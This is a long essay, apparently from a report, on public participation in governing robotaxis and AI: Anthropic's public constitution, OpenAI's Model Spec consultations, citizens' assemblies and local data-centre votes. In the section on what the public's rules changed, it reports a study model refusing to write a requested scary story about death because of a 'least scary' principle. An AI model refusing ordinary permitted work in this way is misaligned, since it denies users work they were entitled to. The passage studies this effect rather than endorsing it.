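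The ban is consistent with Waymo's 82% figure, which is based on injuries that have happened, whereas the DMV was trying to prevent one, probably to a road worker. The ban also suggests that the control dilemma is less severe for robotaxis than it was for leaded petrol. The state amended a permit, and Waymo could take its whole fleet off the freeways without rebuilding anything. A regulator can still correct the driving after thousands of cars are on the road, if it learns of the problem and has kept the power to act.

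### What the safety figures leave out

After Brown's death, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a journalist to "do the math", claiming that Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives a year if everyone had it. Stilgoe replied that people also care about who controls a risk, how fairly it is distributed and whether anyone can explain a failure. Musk had no good evidence for his number, but Waymo's record makes his argument much stronger than it was in 2016. If Waymo's cars prevent four injury crashes in five, delaying their use also leads to injuries. Nobody could have learned that rate from a consultation held before the cars were on the road.

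It could have discussed questions that do not depend on crash statistics, such as who should have priority in the street. Stilgoe recounts in his essay how the American car industry persuaded cities in the 1920s to reorganise streets around cars and to treat people who walked in the road as "jaywalkers". He feared that self-driving cars would bring similar pressure. For *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) interviewed 50 developers, researchers and others, and found that one way of making the cars work was to "reduce the complexity of the space" around them. After Herzberg's death, the city of Tempe replaced a decorative brick path where she had crossed with rocks that are hard to walk on. This made the road simpler for cars by making it harder for people on foot, though it may well have been sensible.

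The regulators who issue permits have given jobs even less attention, since safety tests don't show what happens to taxi and lorry drivers. California's legislature tried to deal with part of the problem in 2023 by passing a bill to keep a human in heavy self-driving lorries, but the governor vetoed it. *Reframing the governance of automotive automation*, which reports on British workshops with interested groups, concluded that tests on open roads can supply only part of what governments need to know in advance.

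Emergency access is the clearest missed opportunity, because firefighters could have described the problem before anyone issued a permit. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. The city objected to any expansion but had no power over the permits. That month, a state commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. The state legislature addressed the problem the following year. Since July 2026, companies have had two minutes to redirect their cars after emergency officials tell them to avoid an area.

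## AI companies that asked the public how models should behave

Chatbot companies, unlike self-driving car companies, which needed permission to use public roads, needed no permit. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff had decided which requests the chatbot should refuse and how it should handle disputed subjects. The public could have a say in such rules only if a company asked them, which OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both began to do in 2023.

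### Why companies rarely asked

Few AI companies had previously asked the public how models should behave. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people about public participation, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside experts. The researchers worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that accepts no money from technology companies. Most interviewees already had an interest in the subject, yet few could say much about what their own company was doing. The method they mentioned most often was asking outside specialists to comment on a product.

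Interviewees described several obstacles to public participation. It is slow and expensive, and most technical staff have no training in it. It was often unclear who was responsible for it, so individuals started projects on their own and rarely learned from one another. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, because a good method might be commercially valuable and publicity might hurt their reputation. Some interviewees also worried about exploiting participants from marginalised groups. One interviewee, whose company funded participation well, had been told to "go back and get a different answer".

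Companies also had weak incentives to consult the public. Some interviewees felt that companies had an obligation to do so, and others thought consultation led to better products and so to higher profits. Staff at larger companies often had to justify it in terms of revenue. Public criticism gave them little help, and one interviewee said five years of headlines had not affected the share price. Most interviewees wanted regulation to give companies a reason to consult, though one expected companies to look for ways around it.

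Twelve volunteers cannot show how common participation was, and some may have kept quiet about confidential projects. But people interested in the subject were more likely than their colleagues to have heard of any projects, so their vague answers are fairly good evidence that there were few.

### Rules by vote at Anthropic

Anthropic was well placed to use the public's views because it already trained its models using a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary English. In this method, called Constitutional AI, the model writes pairs of responses to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model is trained on these choices. The older method relied on paid workers to choose between responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that a constitution is more transparent because outsiders can read and debate it, but cannot easily see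 why the workers chose as they did.

Anthropic wrote its first constitution itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what the public would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who had read about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. They thought the filter would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss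 it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add a statement of their own. They did not discuss the statements with each other. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants contributed 1,127. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that a change to the constitution could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements.

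Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72. A statement that one group supported and the other rejected scored close to zero, so the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

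Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles, and Anthropic's had 58.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the scoring protects the smaller of the two groups, though not a minority whose members are spread across both. The scoring also removes the subjects on which people disagree most. For example, participants were divided over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, and the researchers left out both statements. A chatbot still has to answer questions where the two conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

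### What the public's rules changed

The two constitutions shared roughly half of their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. It had no close equivalent of Anthropic's rules on medical advice or on content suitable for children. Some of the overlap arose because the organisers had based seven of their 21 opening statements on Anthropic's constitution. Five of those seven reappear in the public constitution in nearly the same words, although participants had to vote for them.

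The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public and standard models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a broad test of knowledge, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. On a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives them too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution specifically mentioned.

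Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models' harm ratings differed by 22 points on a scale like the one used for chess players, which means raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. The paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better, but the gap is small.

Although a representative sample of Americans had written the rules, the public model's answers to opinion-poll questions resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so they seem to have wanted a neutral assistant rather than one that shared their views. The public model was more forthcoming about some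 disputed facts. For example, it explained that the moon landings were real, whereas the standard model responded that it had no view.

Some rules had effects that the voters probably did not intend. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the standard model wrote one. Participants had voted on general rules without seeing what a model would do with them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, notes that nobody had studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

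The instructions had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes" at a leading AI laboratory, but their part was small. Anthropic did not use the whole public constitution in its products. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs

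In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One went to the Recursive Public project, which *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes as a pilot for a continuing series of discussions, each using the results of the last. The think tank Chatham House ran it with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a volunteer community that had used Polis to help settle public disputes in Taiwan, including one over Uber.

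The project had an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212. Just over 700 people took part in the online discussions. The organisers recruited through newsletters, social media and their own contacts, and did not try to make the groups representative. About half of the international group worked in or around AI, and about two-thirds were men.

Anthropic had asked only for rules about a chatbot's behaviour, but Recursive Public first let the international group choose what to discuss, and its members soon began discussing power and profit. They broadly agreed that everyone should share the benefits of AI, that people should be paid when companies use their data, and that regulation should take account of AI's energy use. They opposed a single company or state controlling all AI development. Of their 389 statements, 307 won at least 70% agreement.

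The organisers then asked the other two groups a narrower question, whether an AI system's answers on subjects such as women's rights should vary from country to country. Only two of 51 statements reached 70% in the youth group, compared with 43 of 75 in the Taiwanese group. The youth group voted 195 to 74 against ChatGPT following the laws of a country that does not respect human rights, but 144 to 106 for its answers to reflect local traditions in very religious countries.

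About 40 people in Taiwan also met in person. Most of them thought that AI companies should not decide whether an answer was biased, but they could not agree on who should.

Devine and colleagues conclude that people often agree on broad questions about AI but disagree about more specific decisions. This is plausible, since people can agree that AI should benefit everyone without giving anything up. However, their figures do not prove it, because different people answered the broad question and the specific one.

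vTaiwan's discussions normally lead to a decision by the Taiwanese authorities, but this one led only to a report for OpenAI, which had said that the experiments would not bind it. The team recommended building the next trial around one concrete company decision and giving participants some power over it. OpenAI set up a small team of its own in January 2024 to work on public input, which it called collective alignment.

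### The Model Spec consultation

In May 2024, OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, the document stating how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented it as a way for people to understand and discuss the choices involved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with about 1,000 people directly influenced some changes in the February 2025 version, though the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

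OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a fuller account of a consultation that the company reported that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own languages. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses. For each prompt, three of the four responses represented different opinions about the best answer.

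This avoided one weakness of Anthropic's experiment, since people could see what a rule meant in practice. But OpenAI then had to work out which rules the participants' rankings implied. It gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

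The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it compares people's judgments with one model's reading of the Model Spec, which is often open to interpretation. OpenAI also notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it ranked the responses. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

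OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, it used a reasoning model to look for patterns, draft new wording and test whether that wording would have matched people's rankings better. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed more, including that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have handled a much larger consultation. Staff then reviewed the proposals against the company's safety policy and product plans. They did not ask participants whether their views had been understood correctly.

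OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, reproduces one of the changes that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI turned down or postponed two other ideas:

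- Many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said that this fitted its existing intentions, but that it needed more research and safeguards first.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of what OpenAI accepted and declined. The refusal on political targeting was sensible, because participants had ranked responses to individual prompts and nobody had asked them what would happen if millions of people used the same feature during an election. But participants also had little control. The change OpenAI accepted clarified an existing rule, and OpenAI alone decided which of their other wishes to act on.

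### What the companies have done since

OpenAI has continued to revise the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that covered teenagers, questions based on false premises, and how models should describe their own limits. Another update, on 29 October, gave clearer guidance on five core values, human oversight, memory and personalisation, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment and other kinds of public feedback.

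Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with a long essay explaining how Claude should behave and why. Its staff wrote the new constitution and asked outside experts for comments, but did not repeat the 2023 vote. Meta consulted more than 1,500 people in four countries about chatbots in a 2023 forum with Stanford University, but it has not published rules for its models based on the results.

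No leading company appears to train a current model on rules that the public wrote. OpenAI comes closest, because public consultations have changed small parts of the document that guides its models, but its staff can rewrite those parts at any time.

### Which questions were open

The exercises differed in who chose the questions and in how far the answers could reach.

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | What participants could influence | What followed |
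|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The organisers set the subject, and participants proposed the rules | The values, tone and refusals of an experimental model | One principle in Claude's constitution |
| Recursive Public, 2023 | Participants set the first agenda, and the organisers chose the narrower question | The contents of a report to OpenAI | OpenAI had not tied any decision to it |
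| Model Spec consultation, 2025 | OpenAI chose the prompts and responses | Default rules on sensitive subjects, including refusals | At least one clarification, on political content |

None of these projects let participants decide whether a company should build a more capable model, how fast, or who should profit. Participants in Recursive Public raised the issues of power and profit themselves, but could only put their views on record. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

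There is a good case for asking the public narrow questions. A company can act on a preference between two responses, and an ordinary user is well qualified to give one. Someone on a product team told Groves and colleagues that clear goals for a conversation produced much clearer feedback. Another interviewee recalled a project where the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI models in general, and the company saw no useful result. People cannot easily discuss the effects of a general-purpose model, because it has thousands of uses. The British nanotechnology exercises also support narrow questions, since EPSRC's ranking was easier to use than the NanoJury's broader wishes. Participants give up their evenings, and they may well prefer a small change to a report that nobody uses.

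The evidence from AI companies supports only part of this argument. Both narrow exercises changed some wording, while no one can show that Recursive Public did. But asking a narrow question did not guarantee that the company would accept the answer. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules.

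A narrow question can also be important. EPSRC asked people which research should receive £15 million. An AI company could ask whether to delay a particular model until outside testers finish testing it, or whether to sell a particular product to children. These questions are as specific as a choice between four responses, and participants could study the evidence before answering. Acting on the answers could reduce the company's sales or let a rival get ahead, which probably explains why companies have preferred to ask about tone and refusals.

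## Citizens' assemblies and local votes on AI

When Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public, the companies chose most of the questions. A Swiss university and an American county have since let randomly selected residents write their own recommendations on AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided whether companies could build data centres there, often because residents had forced the vote.

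Following Brian Wynne, STS researchers call the assemblies "invited" participation and the campaigns behind many of the votes "uninvited" participation. In invited participation, an institution decides that the public should have a say, and usually chooses the subject, the participants and the form of the answer. In uninvited participation, people organise around a concern of their own. The vine trial at Colmar involved both kinds. A committee invited by INRA redesigned the trial, and activists pulled up the vines on their own initiative.

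*From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* (Wehling, 2012) argues that uninvited groups usually achieve more than invited ones. Its main examples are organisations of patients with rare diseases, which pay for small research projects, collect patients' experiences of treatments and connect research teams. They keep going for years and are open about their own interests. Organisers of consensus conferences, by contrast, often look for people with no opinion on the subject, who are also least likely to press for action afterwards.

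The comparison makes the patients' groups look slightly better than they are, because groups that fail tend to disappear before anyone studies them. Wehling also admits that leaders may not speak for ordinary members, and that some groups take money from drug companies. He warns against distinguishing too sharply between independent groups and organised exercises such as consensus conferences. After a consensus conference on nanotechnology in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2005, for example, several participants formed an independent group and organised their own public events.

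Governments tend to prefer hearing from people they have invited to those who come uninvited. De Saille (2014), in *Dis-inviting the Unruly Public*, describes policymakers who asked for dialogue while treating protesters as anti-scientific and a threat to the economy. On AI, governments have often invited the public only to comment. *Lost in Translation* (2025) assessed how the United States, Colombia and Australia had consulted people on AI policy, and found that all three informed the public, asked for its views and acknowledged them, but did not involve people in the decisions.

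### Forty people near Lausanne

In November 2025, the AI centre of EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to hold a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the final report.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 of them were willing to take part for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers in a weighted lottery, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. The share with a degree was 44% among respondents, 49% among volunteers and 37.5% in the final group, so the lottery corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. It could not correct for the fact that nine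 in ten people never replied. The organisers think some of them felt they knew too little about AI.

In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to control the development of AI strictly, and 90% thought an AI system should always tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Only 10% trusted technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, while 57% trusted universities.

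The assembly met over two weekends. On the first, members heard from AI specialists and two members of the national parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second, they reduced these to five issues and wrote proposals for each, editing the final wording together on a large screen. They did not use AI. Among their 20 proposals were these:

- The federal government should create an office for AI and new technologies, and pay for AI research over the long term.
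- It should tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.
- A Swiss label should certify that a person made a work, and authors should be able to refuse to let AI use or alter theirs.
- An independent body should audit whether organisations and individuals use AI ethically.
- Public funding for sports clubs, scouts and theatres should rise, so that people keep meeting one another.

The last of these resembles the NanoJury's wish for more leisure time, but it names something that a government can pay for.

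Members had much more control over the agenda than the participants in OpenAI's consultation. The organisers had a stake in the outcome, though. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day, and the proposal on research funding names EPFL as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and people in the region already trusted universities before the lectures, so members might well have asked for research money anyway. Some other speakers came from outside EPFL, but there would have been less room for doubt if an outsider had given the introductory lecture.

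Members also became more favourable to AI on average, according to an exit survey that 39 of them completed. Participants in the GM Nation? debate reportedly became less favourable to GM crops, so learning about a technology does not always shift opinion in the same direction.

The assembly's weak point was its link to people who could act on its proposals. The university had decided to hold the assembly, and a foundation helped pay for it, so no minister or parliament had promised a reply. The final report, published in February 2026, mentions no official response. It calls the proposals a working basis for political reflection and says the next steps are to publicise them and explore how to use them.

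### Snohomish County

An assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had a narrower subject, the county's own use of AI, and a clearer recipient for its recommendations, the county council. In 2025 two public broadcasters revealed that officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Two county councillors, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, then suggested the assembly's subject, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that the council agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations.

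The organisers sent out 15,000 letters and paid each participant $500. Their accounts, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, give the size of the assembly as 40. But the fullest account, KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who spoke to the group, puts it at 29. The voting figures support the lower number, because one proposal received 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. Perhaps 40 people accepted and some dropped out.

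The assembly met for three weekends in spring 2026. Early on, members saw a list of the AI tools the county already had, including cameras that read number plates and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. "Why are we here if they're already using this?" one member asked, with an expletive. Because the tools were already in place, the assembly was not upstream in Wilsdon and Willis's sense, but the county had few rules about them and could still write more.

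On the last day, members voted anonymously on their phones, and 35 recommendations reached the 80% needed to pass. They include telling residents whenever AI has helped to write an email to them, leaving final decisions to people, and giving residents legal recourse if the county leaks their data. Members also asked for an oversight board of experts, residents and county staff, which would classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

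A high threshold gives the council recommendations that are hard to dismiss as one faction's views, but it also keeps disputed questions out of the recommendations, as Anthropic's scoring method did. The assembly's final report partly offsets this by also listing proposals that won between 50% and 80% support.

The organisers had said that members would start with a blank page. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, found that whenever someone raised the environmental effects of data centres, the facilitators steered the group back to the assembly's topic. Jillian Youngblood, whose organisation ran the sessions, replied that they had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. Yet the county controls land use, so the council could restrict data centres. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* that the same council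 stopped data-centre development for at least six months in June, before the assembly had presented its report.

Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators appended these to the report. This was uninvited participation inside an invited process, and it probably helped the council better understand what residents cared about.

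*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the assembly presented its report on 8 July and that the council formally recognised its work. Recognition does not commit the council to anything, and councillors had said only that they would consider turning the recommendations into law. That is still more than the Swiss assembly obtained. The county owns or rents the tools in question, so it could adopt most of the 35 recommendations without asking anyone else.

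### A national assembly in Ireland

Ireland has gone further than most countries in connecting citizens' assemblies to decisions. An Irish assembly recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. The Irish parliament's committee on AI has called for a national citizens' assembly on AI. Convening one takes a resolution of parliament, which in practice needs the government's support. The government already has an expert AI Advisory Council, which it appointed in January 2024.

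Even a national assembly's influence depends on what ministers do with its proposals. An assembly on gender equality proposed that the constitution should oblige the state to support care. The government put weaker wording to a referendum in March 2024, and 74% of voters rejected it.

### A witness to the AI race

None of these assemblies could affect how fast companies develop more powerful models. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want one that could. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They published it in September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies had agreed that the pace of development was a problem.

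They describe a race among American companies within a race between the United States and China. The companies and many officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down, so the rivalry with China helps keep the companies free of such rules.

Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often treat them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. In Landemore and Tang's analogy, the stag is AI developed slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that one company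 or country can gain by racing on.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company.

| | All its rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 3 |

The company does best to slow down if it is more than 75% sure that all the others will, since 75% of 4 is 3. That level of confidence is hard to reach with several rivals. If the company has four rivals and is 90% sure of each independently, the chance that all of them slow down is only about 66%, so it races. Moderate doubt about each rival is enough to keep all the companies racing, even though everyone would be better off slowing down.

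On this view, the companies need assurance more than compulsion. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness every party believes. Outside evaluators could do some of the verifying, but the companies would hire them and set the risk thresholds themselves. That would not satisfy a competitor, let alone a rival government, though an assembly that belonged to neither side might.

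The assembly's authority would therefore depend on whether it is believed. Landemore and Tang reject the idea that only a world power could slow the race, and their argument relies on trust rather than penalties. Their title suggests that the people would also set the pace, which is a separate task from monitoring whether others keep to it.

The argument depends on the numbers in the bottom row. Suppose that racing while everyone else slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting advantage. Racing is then the better choice whatever the others do, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A trustworthy witness could even make matters worse by telling a company that its rivals have slowed and it can take the lead. The witness would still help if it caught a cheat quickly, because the others could then resume racing and keep the lead short. Landemore and Tang reply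 that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That persuades a government that believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to prefer a joint slowdown.

### Speed, compliance and expertise

Deliberation takes time. Snohomish County's assembly covered a modest subject in one county, and it still needed about ten weeks from its first session to its report, not counting recruitment. A global assembly would need interpreters and members from countries with little internet access. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says that a global, in-person process would be the right choice if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be.

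One answer is to deliberate before an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and that assemblies review afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. This would work best for emergencies that people can already describe, such as the use of a model in a large cyberattack. A permanent assembly would also save the months organisers spend on recruitment. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that people were already setting up a global assembly, which would deal with climate change first.

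Compliance is the harder problem. No state would have to obey the assembly, and governments have ignored mini-publics that they had much more reason to heed. An earlier Global Assembly, in 2021, brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change, and the governments at that year's summit in Glasgow were free to disregard its declaration. Landemore and Tang can fairly answer that the assembly would act as a witness, so governments would only need to believe it. But Beijing and Washington may not both believe the same hundred or thousand people. The Swiss organisers relied on a government office for their addresses. Organisers of a global assembly might avoid official lists, as those of 2021 did by drawing places from a population map and recruiting people there, but members from an authoritarian country would still have to go home. A rival government could reasonably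 wonder how freely they had spoken.

A different difficulty is that judging whether a company has really slowed down requires technical knowledge of its computers, its training runs and what its unreleased models can do. Assembly members could not check this themselves, so they would have to rely on inspectors, and a government that distrusts the inspectors will not trust an assembly that repeats their findings. Members could usefully choose the inspectors, hear the companies' objections and decide how much risk is acceptable, though the last of these takes technical knowledge as well as values. In Snohomish County, one group proposed that the county should abandon any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit nearer 5%. The right figure depends on the system, since mistranslating a leaflet matters less than asking the wrong question of someone reporting a heart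 attack.

The proposal is strongest as a way to settle which risks people would accept, a question companies now answer for themselves. It is much less convincing as a way to make rival governments trust each other, which probably requires inspectors and a way to monitor computing power that both have agreed to.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

Unlike members of these assemblies, American voters had the legal power to decide. The first vote was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a developer planned a $15 billion data-centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that residents approved limits on future data centres by about two to one in April 2026. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, which stopped at least one that was nearly ready to build, according to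 CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on 3 November, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, *Newsweek*, 2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, less than a hundredth of what the Port Washington campus would need. Five others banned data centres altogether.

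Some of the defeats were only symbolic. Mahoney (2026) writes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that every community except Harwood either banned construction or halted planned projects. But Trapnell lists non-binding advisory questions in Illinois and New Jersey.

More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than elected officials, and 77% of voters opposed the data centres, according to Mahoney. That figure is weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole, because it comes only from places where someone cared enough to arrange a vote. But an October poll by Bowling Green State University found wider opposition, with 71% of Ohioans favouring a temporary ban on building more data centres.

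*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how a volunteer movement called Conserve Ohio supported changes to the charters of ten Ohio cities and villages, all of which passed. A charter is a city's basic law, and in Ohio only another vote can change it, so a council cannot reverse the result on its own. Granville's council therefore has to follow the rule its residents made, whereas the Snohomish assembly could only ask its council to consider 35 ideas.

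Janesville, Wisconsin, chose a rule that works like a stage gate. The city must now get voters' approval before allowing any project costing more than $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former car-factory site. Ballotpedia reports that a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings there. Voters can therefore judge an actual design, and the developer has a reason to improve it.

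Timing also mattered because voters could stop a building before construction, when it was still cheap to change. A company cannot run a data centre without a site. But Port Washington limited only future data centres, when the city already had a very large project.

### What a town cannot decide

A local vote covers only what happens inside the town. People mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution, all reasonable concerns about a data centre next door. They did not vote on what the computers would be used for, who would profit or whether a company should train a more powerful model. A company that loses in one town can try another, and Mahoney notes that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. If well-organised towns keep them out, the burden may fall more heavily on places with fewer volunteers.

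Other people with a stake had no vote. Power grids cross town boundaries, so neighbours may pay for a data centre that a town approves. They may also lose jobs and tax revenue if the town bans one.

Enough local refusals could still slow AI development, especially if states join in. According to Ruddock, the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in building data centres. Voters worried about their bills might then influence the pace of AI development more than a global assembly set up for that purpose. But they would do so unintentionally, and they would have no way to tell a data centre that trains a dangerous model from one that stores hospital records.

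A yes-or-no ballot also gives voters little help thinking through the choice. Assemblies are good at providing that help, and organisers can combine the two. In 2019 Demoscan, the association that designed the Swiss AI assembly, asked a panel of residents in the town of Sion to study a national ballot measure on housing. It sent the panel's report to the town's voters before the vote. A panel in Janesville could question the developer about water and electricity, and tell voters which promises the city could enforce.

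## Applying constructive assessment to a frontier AI company

The towns that voted on data centres in November 2026 could block their construction, but had no say over the models that companies train in them. A frontier AI company decides for itself when to train a model, when to sell it and what to use it for. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) could give outsiders a part in those decisions, if enough is still open to change.

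### What is already hard to change

More than a billion people use AI, and the construction that supports it is large enough to affect national employment. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune (December 2026) reported Goldman Sachs's estimate that US employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

Some companies have also come to rely on particular models. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted such models, which are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They had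 a reason to stress the difficulty, because they want to keep the models out of federal contracts. But a company that has built products around a customised model would have to repeat much of that work to switch.

Entrenchment is uneven, though. Data centres show all of Collingridge's warning signs, from long lead times to specialised infrastructure. Individual models show fewer, since developers replace them within months. A company can also still change what it lets its models do internally fairly easily, but perhaps not for long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A company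 that gets so much help from its models will find it hard to do without them, so the use of AI in AI research is a good subject for early assessment.

### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

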